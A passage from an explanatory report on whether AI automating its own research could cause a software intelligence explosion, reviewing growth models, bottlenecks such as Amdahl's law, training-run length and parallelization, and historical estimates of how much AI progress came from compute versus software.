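| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |

In about 60% of the runs, AI progressed more in less than a year than it would in three years at recent rates. In about 20%, it progressed more in less than a year than it would in ten.

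The estimate of r starts from 1.4, a figure for training efficiency in computer vision, and goes through five adjustments.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Better training also makes systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run count too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new scales of hardware to find methods for | 1.7 |
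| People and earlier AI will already have found the easier improvements | 1.2 |

Some of these steps are based on evidence. The doubling in the first row, for example, is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. But every step is larger than the 0.2 gap between the final figure and 1, so a reasonable person could change any one of them and reverse the conclusion about acceleration. When Forethought counts only gains in the cost of running models, the estimate is between 1 and 2.

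The chance of three years of AI progress in one year seems to depend less on r than on the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently accounted for half of AI progress, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. A sixfold speed-up lasting one year would produce that much without further acceleration, and their range for the initial speed-up gives about a 60% chance that it exceeds six. The full model gives almost exactly the same chance of three years of progress in one.

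Evidence for the speed-up is thin. Five researchers surveyed about the same hypothetical workforce estimated that it would speed up overall progress by a factor of 2 to 20. The average was 5, equivalent to 10 for software alone. When asked about each source of improvement separately, they gave higher figures, equivalent to 28 for software. A simple economic calculation gives 15, because running 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8 and having each think 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be conservative. If they are roughly right, the largest change in pace would come at the start, and institutions would not get the gradual build-up of the 17-month example.

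### What sets the ceiling

Davidson and Houlden estimate the ceiling on improvement by comparing AI with human learning. They assume that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 arithmetic operations, and that training the first AI able to automate all AI research takes 10^28. Matching the efficiency of human learning would then be a 10,000-fold improvement, or four factors of ten. They allow for a range of two to six factors of ten.

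Davidson and Houlden also list ways AI could learn more efficiently than humans. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years. By the rules of thumb for training language models, that is far too little data for a network that size, and correcting the imbalance might save a factor of 10 to 100,000. A student also spends much of the day on things irrelevant to AI research, and evolution was limited to building brains from cells that signal slowly. Multiplying such gains together gave 4 to 14 further factors of ten, but Davidson and Houlden cut the top of that range to 10 because the list might count some gains twice. Adding these to the gains from matching human learning gives the range of 6 to 16.

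They call this input a "massive remaining uncertainty". The largest measured gain in training efficiency they cite is a factor of 100 over three years, for models at the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, whereas their range for this input starts at a factor of a million. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the model allows ten years of progress in one year only if the ceiling is at least a factor of 10 billion away.

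How long progress keeps accelerating also depends on how r falls as software approaches its ceiling. If r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, and progress then slows. Davidson and Houlden concede that this assumption could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse much earlier if further gains required huge experiments, or hold up until software was within a factor of ten of its ceiling. They cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that an explosion would last for more than about one tenfold improvement in algorithms.

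Critics can also object that AI would go from helping researchers to replacing them gradually, and that earlier systems would already have made many of the easy improvements, leaving less room for a sudden jump. Davidson and Houlden reply with a version of their model in which the speed-up builds over five years. The chance of three years' progress in one hardly changes, at 59%, and the chance of ten years' progress rises to 32%. But this version also starts with a higher r and a more distant ceiling, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a gradual start. Another version, which shortens training runs as progress accelerates, puts the same two chances at 57% and 19%.

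### Objections to the equation itself

Even with a ceiling, the equation adds researchers together, so enough weak ones can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree. Ho and Whitfill similarly note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world.

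The correction could raise or lower r. If talent matters much more than the number of researchers, each gain in capability adds more research labour than the equation includes, and the true r is higher. But measuring output by intelligence would also make measured past progress slower, since intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, and that would lower r.

Economists have tested the equation mainly on growth of a few percent a year, but here it has to cover workforces that grow a thousandfold in a few years. It sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that a large enough workforce could make unlimited progress in five minutes. Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the existing quality of software limits what extra researchers can add at any moment. This avoids that absurd result, but Ho and Whitfill note that it makes the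 model harder to estimate. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu instead treat compute for experiments as a separate input, and find that r above 1 may then not be enough for an intelligence explosion.

Ho and Whitfill doubt that more statistical work on the existing data would settle much. They would prefer experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. The companies that could run such an experiment at full scale are already automating their research.

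## What could slow the loop: unautomated tasks and the length of each round

People still do part of the work in AI research, and a new model takes months to train. The standard growth equation instead assumes that AI systems do all the research and that each improvement immediately speeds up the next.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that processors can share. The same arithmetic applies to any job. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

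1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of it 30 times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to three and the other ten stay as they were, so the project takes 13 days, which is 7.7 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would leave the ten days of human work, limiting the speed-up to tenfold. A hundredfold speed-up would require AI to do at least 99% of the work.

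Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. If that share had taken no time, and AI had given no help with the rest, the work as a whole would have gone about 1.35 times as fast.

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, but research is more flexible. When programming is abundant and judgement is scarce, a team can run more experiments and think less carefully about each. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is zero, the proportions are fixed and Amdahl's law applies exactly. At higher values, one kind of work can partly make up for another, though below 1 the scarcer kind still eventually becomes a bottleneck.

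### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli's model of AI research is built on this idea. Some research tasks are ones that AI can do, and the rest need people. Capability, in the model, is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of inference compute yields on those tasks. (An AI system that starts writing better code at the same cost therefore counts as more efficient, although most people would call it more capable.)

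If AI can do a share α of the tasks and a company employs L researchers, then even unlimited AI labour cannot raise its research capacity above

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. With σ at zero, automating 90% of tasks allows a tenfold gain, as Amdahl's law says. Tadepalli uses a central value of 0.61, and the limit then rises to about 370-fold. Whether the last 10% of human work is a severe constraint thus depends heavily on a number that economists have estimated only roughly.

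The table applies the model, with σ at 0.61, to an imaginary company with 1,000 human researchers. Each entry gives the company's research capacity as a number of researchers.

| AI labour available | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 researchers' worth | 4,200 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 18,000 researchers' worth | 4,700 | 18,400 | 19,000 |
| Unlimited | 5,900 | 370,000 | 134 million |

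When AI can do only half the tasks, doubling its efficiency hardly helps, because 1,000 people cannot keep up with the other half. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the activities that don't improve come to dominate the total cost. Raising AI's capability from 90% to 99% of tasks in the top row adds nothing, because the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks, and its total labour can never exceed that of the 1,000 people plus the 9,000 AI researchers.

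A software intelligence explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli measures each as a return on research. Efficiency returns are r applied to the cost of running models. Capability returns are the number of times the limit set by human work doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1, and the lower one eventually determines how fast progress goes.

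The share of research that AI can do is not something anyone records in detail, so Tadepalli infers its growth from the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. About 46% of that growth came from software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.31. Research staff grew at a rate of 0.86 a year. Capability returns are then

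(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The numerator is how fast software progress shrinks the share of work that only people can do, and the denominator is how fast that share must shrink to keep progress from slowing. With unrounded inputs, the ratio is 3.45. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times.

| | Central estimate | 95% range | Simulations above 1 |
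|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. It is the share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. The capability figure of 3.45 is also well above the median across the simulations, 2.01, because the central values for substitution and task length are towards the favourable end of their ranges.

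A sturdier result is that efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli concludes that regulators could prevent an explosion in the model by holding efficiency returns at or below 1, however quickly capability improves. That would take a cut of only about 6% from the central estimate, but estimates of efficiency growth differ so widely that a regulator could hardly tell whether it had made the cut.

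METR's time horizon is also a limited measure of capability, because it is based mostly on self-contained computer tasks with a clear end, unlike choosing what to investigate next. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. If the work that resists automation is of another kind, the share of it that AI can do may grow much more slowly than the time horizon suggests.

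Tadepalli's model also leaves several things out. In the model, compute is used only to run AI researchers, so a shortage of chips for experiments cannot stop an explosion, though Tadepalli considers such a shortage one of the biggest potential obstacles. AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as an efficiency gain on that task. People always do some of the work, so the model does not cover full automation.

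That last share may depend on companies' choices as well as AI's ability. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers described three stages: AI first speeds up everyone's work but still has to wait for human oversight, then handles parts of projects, and finally runs whole research cycles. One researcher expected people to be the bottleneck at the third stage and said "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means." A company could do so by reviewing less, well before AI could review work as well as the company's staff.

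As long as people still contribute to AI research, adding more AI labour has diminishing returns. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on LessWrong, summarises a model by the economist Tom Cunningham in which AI research resembles picking apples and AI can reach only the lower ones. A company would spend on agents while low apples remain, and then on people. Progress could therefore slow even if AI does research autonomously.

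### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much a gain in one generation of AI adds to the next. They follow the gain around the loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the links gives the strength of the loop, and progress sustains its own acceleration if

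(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

A weak step in the loop can therefore offset a strong one. For example, if doubling algorithmic efficiency made AI far more capable but the extra capability hardly helped researchers, the loop would fade out.

For the return to research they use 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. (The elasticities need a scale without logarithms, so capability in the formula is the exponential of the score.) That leaves the middle link, for which there is almost no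 direct evidence. It has to exceed

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. By this reckoning, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching from one to the other had made its research 15% more productive.

For the recent past, Cunningham and colleagues take a fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8:

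ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the index rises by 4.5 points. At the threshold, those 4.5 points double research effort, which is just enough for the next doubling to take no longer than the last. At 9% a point, they raise research effort by about half, so the next doubling takes longer. To reach the threshold, researchers would have needed to become about 12 times as productive over a 16-point rise in the index.

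Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures only how much faster people do their own tasks, and labour is just one input to research. The staff were using Claude Mythos Preview, not the model that sets the 16 points. Even so, the conclusion that the loop is below the threshold is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when improvements after the main training run are included. Replacing the threefold gain with that figure roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. The threshold rises again if research inputs have also grown faster than they assume, which is likely now that companies spend much more compute on running coding agents.

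An average over 16 points can also hide a rising trend. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent rate would be 17% a point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the rate to increase, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

Progress could cross the threshold and later fall back below it. AI will probably help with some algorithms more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total compute needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency less than doubles. Amdahl's law again limits the gain, this time in the training process that researchers are improving. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. For example, code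 that already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip can improve only twofold.

Cunningham and colleagues draw a similar distinction between narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, and broad capabilities, which matter for the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into the loop. AI could keep getting better at optimising code, where a computer can check whether a change worked, but improve more slowly at jobs whose results are hard to judge or that need data nobody has collected. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate, but economic output would not. People outside the AI companies might see spectacular results in mathematics and software and little change elsewhere. Gains in narrow capabilities could still improve broad ones, for instance if an AI system trying to raise a test score found a way to learn from far fewer examples.

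The calculation assumes a fixed stock of chips. In practice, more capable AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for chips and data that make AI more capable still. This wider loop makes self-sustaining acceleration easier, though Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower because much of it depends on manufacturing and construction.

### Generation time

None of these elasticities gives the length of one round, from one system to the successor it helped make, which Ord calls the generation time. The standard equation leaves it out and treats feedback as continuous. That does no harm for some systems. When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, for example, the howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, which is too short for most people to notice, whereas a step in AI research can last months.

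A doubling time doesn't show how long each round of improvement takes. In the earlier example of a tenfold pace after 17 months, the ninth doubling of software quality took about two weeks. If every round included a three-month training run, each round would have to produce six doublings, or a 64-fold gain, to keep up that pace.

Ord proves that when improvement comes in rounds, capability can reach infinity by a definite date only if two conditions hold:

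- The lengths of all the rounds, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, add up to a finite time.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

The first condition is the harder one to meet. Unless the rounds keep getting shorter, only a finite number fit before any given date, and a finite number of finite gains adds up to a finite total, however large each gain is. The rounds also have to shrink quickly enough. If they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit and there is no singularity. If they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total is two years. The gains don't need to grow. If infinitely many rounds fit into two years, adding the same amount in each round is enough to produce a singularity.

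Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the field, gave the classic example of shrinking rounds in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years. Once there was as much artificial research labour as there were human computer scientists, he reasoned, the cost would halve in two years, and it would halve faster still as the artificial workforce grew. Depending on how much people spent on the machines, his equations reached infinity after 4.6, 11 or 21.5 years. Solomonoff took this to mean that the equations would break down before then, but he still thought the scientific community was very likely to grow a hundredfold within the 11 years.

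Ord gives a simplified version. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Now suppose no round can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to build and test anything new. The first four rounds take as long as before, and every later one takes three months.

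| Years elapsed | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

Growth no longer reaches a singularity and instead becomes exponential after 3.75 years. It is still extremely fast, with computers becoming 16 times as fast every year, a gain that would have taken eight years at the starting pace. A government watching the first three and a half years would have seen exactly the same figures in both cases.

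A minimum length for each round does not limit the gain per round. If three-month rounds multiplied speed by 2, then 4, then 16, then 256, computers would be almost 33,000 times as fast after a year, but the model would still never reach infinity. Ord therefore regards faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity as the normal result when rounds take time. Monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would not show that a singularity was coming.

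Ord sketches how an explosion might unfold if each round improved AI by a fixed percentage. At first, human research produces steady exponential progress. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. When the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. Finally, the improvements run out and capability levels off. The growth rate rises only in the second phase, and the length of that phase depends on how far the rounds can shrink. Institutions may find the third phase just as hard to handle. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of progress into each year.

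### The length of training runs

The loops Ord lists vary widely in how long one round takes. Designing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades, improving the main training process takes months, and rewriting the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools can take seconds. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if the model inside them stays the same.

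The main training run is the obvious obstacle to faster rounds, and it has been getting longer. Epoch AI found that the time leading language models spend in training has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. This growth has a limit, because a company that wants a model by a certain date gains compute by starting earlier but then has to use older chips and algorithms. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) concluded that runs of more than 14 or 15 months would lose to runs that started later. Epoch AI later put the limit at about nine months and expected developers to reach it around 2027.

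The same reasoning suggests that faster progress would shorten the runs. In its simplest form, if chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate of g a year, the best length for a run is 1/g years. A nine-month run is best when they improve almost fourfold a year. If g were ten times as high, the best length would be about four weeks.

Developers can also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. Suppose a run takes 100 days and AI researchers then make training four times as efficient. The developer could train the next model for 50 days on the same chips and still give it twice the effective compute. If every round brought another fourfold gain, used the same way, the runs would last 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 days, and any number of them would take no more than 200 days in total. This is another form of Solomonoff's series. Training can keep getting shorter as long as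 the efficiency gains continue, so a minimum length for each round is more likely to come from steps that do not shrink with it, such as finding out why a large run failed or testing a model before anyone relies on it.

In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note, Tom Davidson similarly tentatively concludes that retraining would delay the acceleration without preventing it. In the note's spreadsheet model, an explosion that starts with a 100-day training run takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and lasts more than ten months unless the inputs are very extreme. Starting from 30 days, it takes about twice as long and lasts more than seven months. Davidson describes the work as rough. If the figures are about right, retraining would give a company's board or a cabinet time for several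 decisions, but a law that took two years to pass would still come too late.

Eth and Davidson also think developers could find ways around long training runs. The most promising is to keep improving a model after its main run, by training it further on particular skills or giving it better tools, since neither requires starting again. But it is uncertain how much AI can improve without a new main run, and a different architecture would normally require one.

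### How many researchers can work at once

Even with short training runs, millions of AI researchers may not be able to divide the work. The standard equation includes no limit on how many can usefully work at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

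Trammell therefore adds a second ingredient, "parallelization technology", which covers whatever lets people or machines split up research, work on the parts simultaneously and put the results together. An accurate simulator of the factory would be one example, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents is another. At any moment, useful research effort equals either the labour available or the amount that this technology can absorb, whichever is smaller. Three outcomes are then possible after full automation:

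- If the technology improves at least as fast as research labour grows, the standard equation still gives the right answer.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than research technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

An r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict an explosion driven by software alone, though an r below 1 would still rule one out. Hardly anyone has tried to measure the other quantity needed for the prediction. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more cheaply, and recording when extra agents begin to duplicate one another's work.

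One reason to expect a limit is that many experiments have steps that must happen in order. More chips allow more experiments at once, but don't make each experiment finish sooner. Another is that researchers need to avoid repeating one another's work and to learn from one another's findings. AIs should be better at this than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know and read the full record of every experiment, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain from the switch to AI. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together.

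*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) goes further and argues that insight is fundamentally serial, so adding more AI systems does not help produce new architectures or theories. This is too strong, because a thousand researchers trying different ideas are more likely to find a good one than a single researcher is, even if each train of thought takes as long as before. Solomonoff thought that a machine n times as large would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share ideas in more detail than speech allows.

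The paper's distinction between more researchers and faster ones is more useful. An AI system that thought 100 times as fast as a person could fit a year of consecutive reasoning into less than four days, without dividing up the work. In Davidson and Houlden's calculation, thinking 30 times as fast raises the pace of research about twice as much as having 30 times as many researchers. But faster researchers would still have to wait for their experiments. If half of a year-long project was thinking and the other half was computations that had to run one after another, researchers who thought 100 times as fast would need just over six months to finish it.

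## The historical record: how much progress came from compute and how much from software

Several estimates of how much AI could speed up its own development assume that software improves about threefold a year. Researchers can't observe that rate directly, so they infer it from past models. They estimate how much of the improvement came from extra training compute and attribute the rest to software, which here means data and training methods as well as algorithms.

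### Growth in training compute

Compute is easier to measure than software progress. Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations went into training each of the better-known models, and its *Training compute of frontier AI models* concluded in 2024 that the number was growing four- to fivefold a year. The number for the largest language models grew faster than that until about mid-2020, as they caught up with the largest systems elsewhere in AI. Four- to fivefold yearly growth from GPT-3, released in 2020, gives about 1 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 operations by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25.

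Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. Developers achieved this with more chips, better chips and longer training runs. The latest part of the trend is the least certain because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, outsiders have little data on the training compute of models since 2024. Developers may struggle to keep up this pace, since the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is now growing only 2.5-fold a year.

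### Software progress as a remainder

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows the method at its plainest. It combines the results of many tests into one capability score, C, and assumes that the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the software. To find k, one compares models of different sizes from the same family, such as Meta's Llama 2. The developer trained them with the same methods and data, so differences in their scores should come from compute. Three generations of Llama models give an average k of 0.168. Subtracting k × ln F from each leading model's score then leaves b, which rose by 0.297 a year. The last step converts that rise into the extra compute that would have produced the same gain:

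e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

On this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given score fell about sixfold a year. This fits reasonably well with the rise in the best models' scores, which was about 0.55 a year. Compute growing 4.5-fold a year would explain 0.168 × ln 4.5, or 0.25, of that, leaving 0.30 for software.

Because k sits in an exponent, a small change in it makes a large difference to the answer.

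| Family used to find k | k | Yearly software gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

Extra compute helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so judging by them, compute accounts for less of the general improvement and software for more. The paper treats the Llama 3.1 figure as suspect but gives no strong reason to drop it.

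The remainder also includes whatever the equation leaves out, such as distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so the larger model's contribution shows up as better software. So does compute that a company uses for later training and does not disclose, and so does training aimed at particular tests, which can raise scores more than general ability. The method also assumes that k stays constant as software improves, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the largest innovations save more compute at larger scales.

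### From threefold to tenfold a year

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded how well each predicted the next word in standard collections of text. In their equation, prediction error depends on a model's size and the amount of its training data, and each passing year has the same effect as increasing both by a fixed percentage. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The result covers only pretraining, the main run in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out later improvements such as training a model to reason.

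Over the nine years from 2014, this rate compounds to a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues caution that no two models in their data show a gain close to that size. The figure is an extrapolation, partly because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute to allow the comparison.

Their equation also assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good software. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this could mislead. Suppose a company with unusually good methods uses less data because it can stay ahead with less. Models trained on more data will then look hardly better than models trained on less. The statistical fit will underestimate how much of the improvement over the years came from data and overestimate how much came from software.

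There is some sign of this bias in the estimates. Experiments that kept the methods fixed put the exponent for data at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit put it at about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is divided by that exponent, so it might be nine times too high on a log scale, which would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 13%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. The bias could also run the other way, if the companies with the most data have the best methods too. In simulations where software really improved by 45% a year, the fit returned 93% when the bias was upward and 16.5% when it was downward.

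In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured progress by METR's time horizon instead of text prediction. Within two families of models, doubling the training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 37%. Across all models, the time horizon had doubled every seven months, which would require effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year if the same relationship held. If compute itself grew fourfold a year, software would account for the remaining factor of 3.5. This central estimate has a 95% interval of about 2 to 37 and includes some gains from training after the main run.

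Other estimates of the yearly gain are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists a guess of fourfold from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of threefold based on the falling price of using openly released models. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two- to sixfold.

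In a February 2026 post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, a joint first author of the 2024 paper, gave a much higher best guess of about tenfold a year for software progress across the whole training process, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This is a judgement based on the available studies, not a new measurement, and Ho acknowledges that it could easily change. One reason for going above threefold is that early reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests. But another comparison in the post gives a lower rate. A small model that OpenAI released in 2025 does far better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, with about the same training compute, which implies a two- to fivefold improvement a year.

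Even higher figures come from studies of how quickly developers catch up with an ability that someone has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a series of scores on a combined index. For each score, it finds the models that reached it with less compute than any before them and fits a line through those models. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. Individual lines range from twofold to 30,000-fold, mostly because each is fitted to only a handful of models. A commenter on the full post on LessWrong suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Rerunning the analysis without them lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, so those two models don't explain it, though the commenter's wider doubt about such scattered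 results stands. The post's forecast for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier, because a follower knows that the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs. The catch-up rate is therefore a better guide to how soon other companies or states could copy a dangerous capability than to how fast the leader could improve itself. If the compute needed to match a leading model falls 16-fold a year, a follower could match it a year later with about 6% of the compute, so a rule that covered only models above a fixed amount of training compute would soon fail to cover the follower's model.

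### How the shares depend on the estimate

Effective compute is a product, so the contributions of its two factors add up only on a logarithmic scale. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software improves threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. The logarithms are 1.50 for compute and 1.10 for software, which sum to 2.60, and compute's share of progress is

ln 4.5 / (ln 4.5 + ln 3) = 1.50 / 2.60 ≈ 58%

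Repeating the calculation with the other estimates changes which source comes out ahead.

| Yearly software gain | Basis | Compute's share | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Low end of the updated interval for Ho and colleagues | 79% | 21% |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 58% | 42% |
| 3.5× | Whitfill and colleagues | 55% | 45% |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 46% | 54% |
| 10× | Ho's 2026 guess | 40% | 60% |
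| 20× | MIRI's expectation for catch-up | 33% | 67% |

Compute and software contribute equally when software improves as fast as compute grows, taken here as 4.5-fold a year. Every study in the table has an uncertainty range that includes that rate. Ho's interval alone, from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, puts compute's share anywhere from 68% down to 28%. Any claim that compute or software has driven most of AI progress therefore depends on the choice of estimate. Using the newer figure of fivefold growth in compute raises compute's share by only one or two percentage points.

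Ho and colleagues concluded in 2024 that compute had contributed more than software. They compared their 22,000-fold software gain with a millionfold increase in compute since 2014, which makes compute about 58% of the combined growth on a log scale. They also used their fitted equation to calculate how much each factor reduced prediction error, averaging over the possible orders of adding the factors. By this method, compute accounted for 60–95% of the reduction. Both results describe pretraining up to 2023.

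The balance may have shifted toward software since then. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the best models' scores rose by 0.35 a year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. If k was 0.168 and compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, the implied software gain rose from less than twofold a year to about 13-fold, and compute's share of progress fell from 72% to 37%. Epoch AI's current data show a similar pattern, with its capability index rising 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Part of this jump could come from compute that outsiders didn't count, since reasoning models need a lot of extra training.

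An institution could use the same statistical method to watch for such shifts. In simulations, it detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of the trials that contained no acceleration, so a regulator could treat an alarm as a reason to investigate but hardly as a trigger for action.

### Better data or better algorithms

A tenfold yearly gain in software efficiency is hard to reconcile with how little the design of language models has changed. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. At tenfold a year, software would have become about a million times as efficient in that time, but Ho sees nothing in the two designs that could explain such a large gain.

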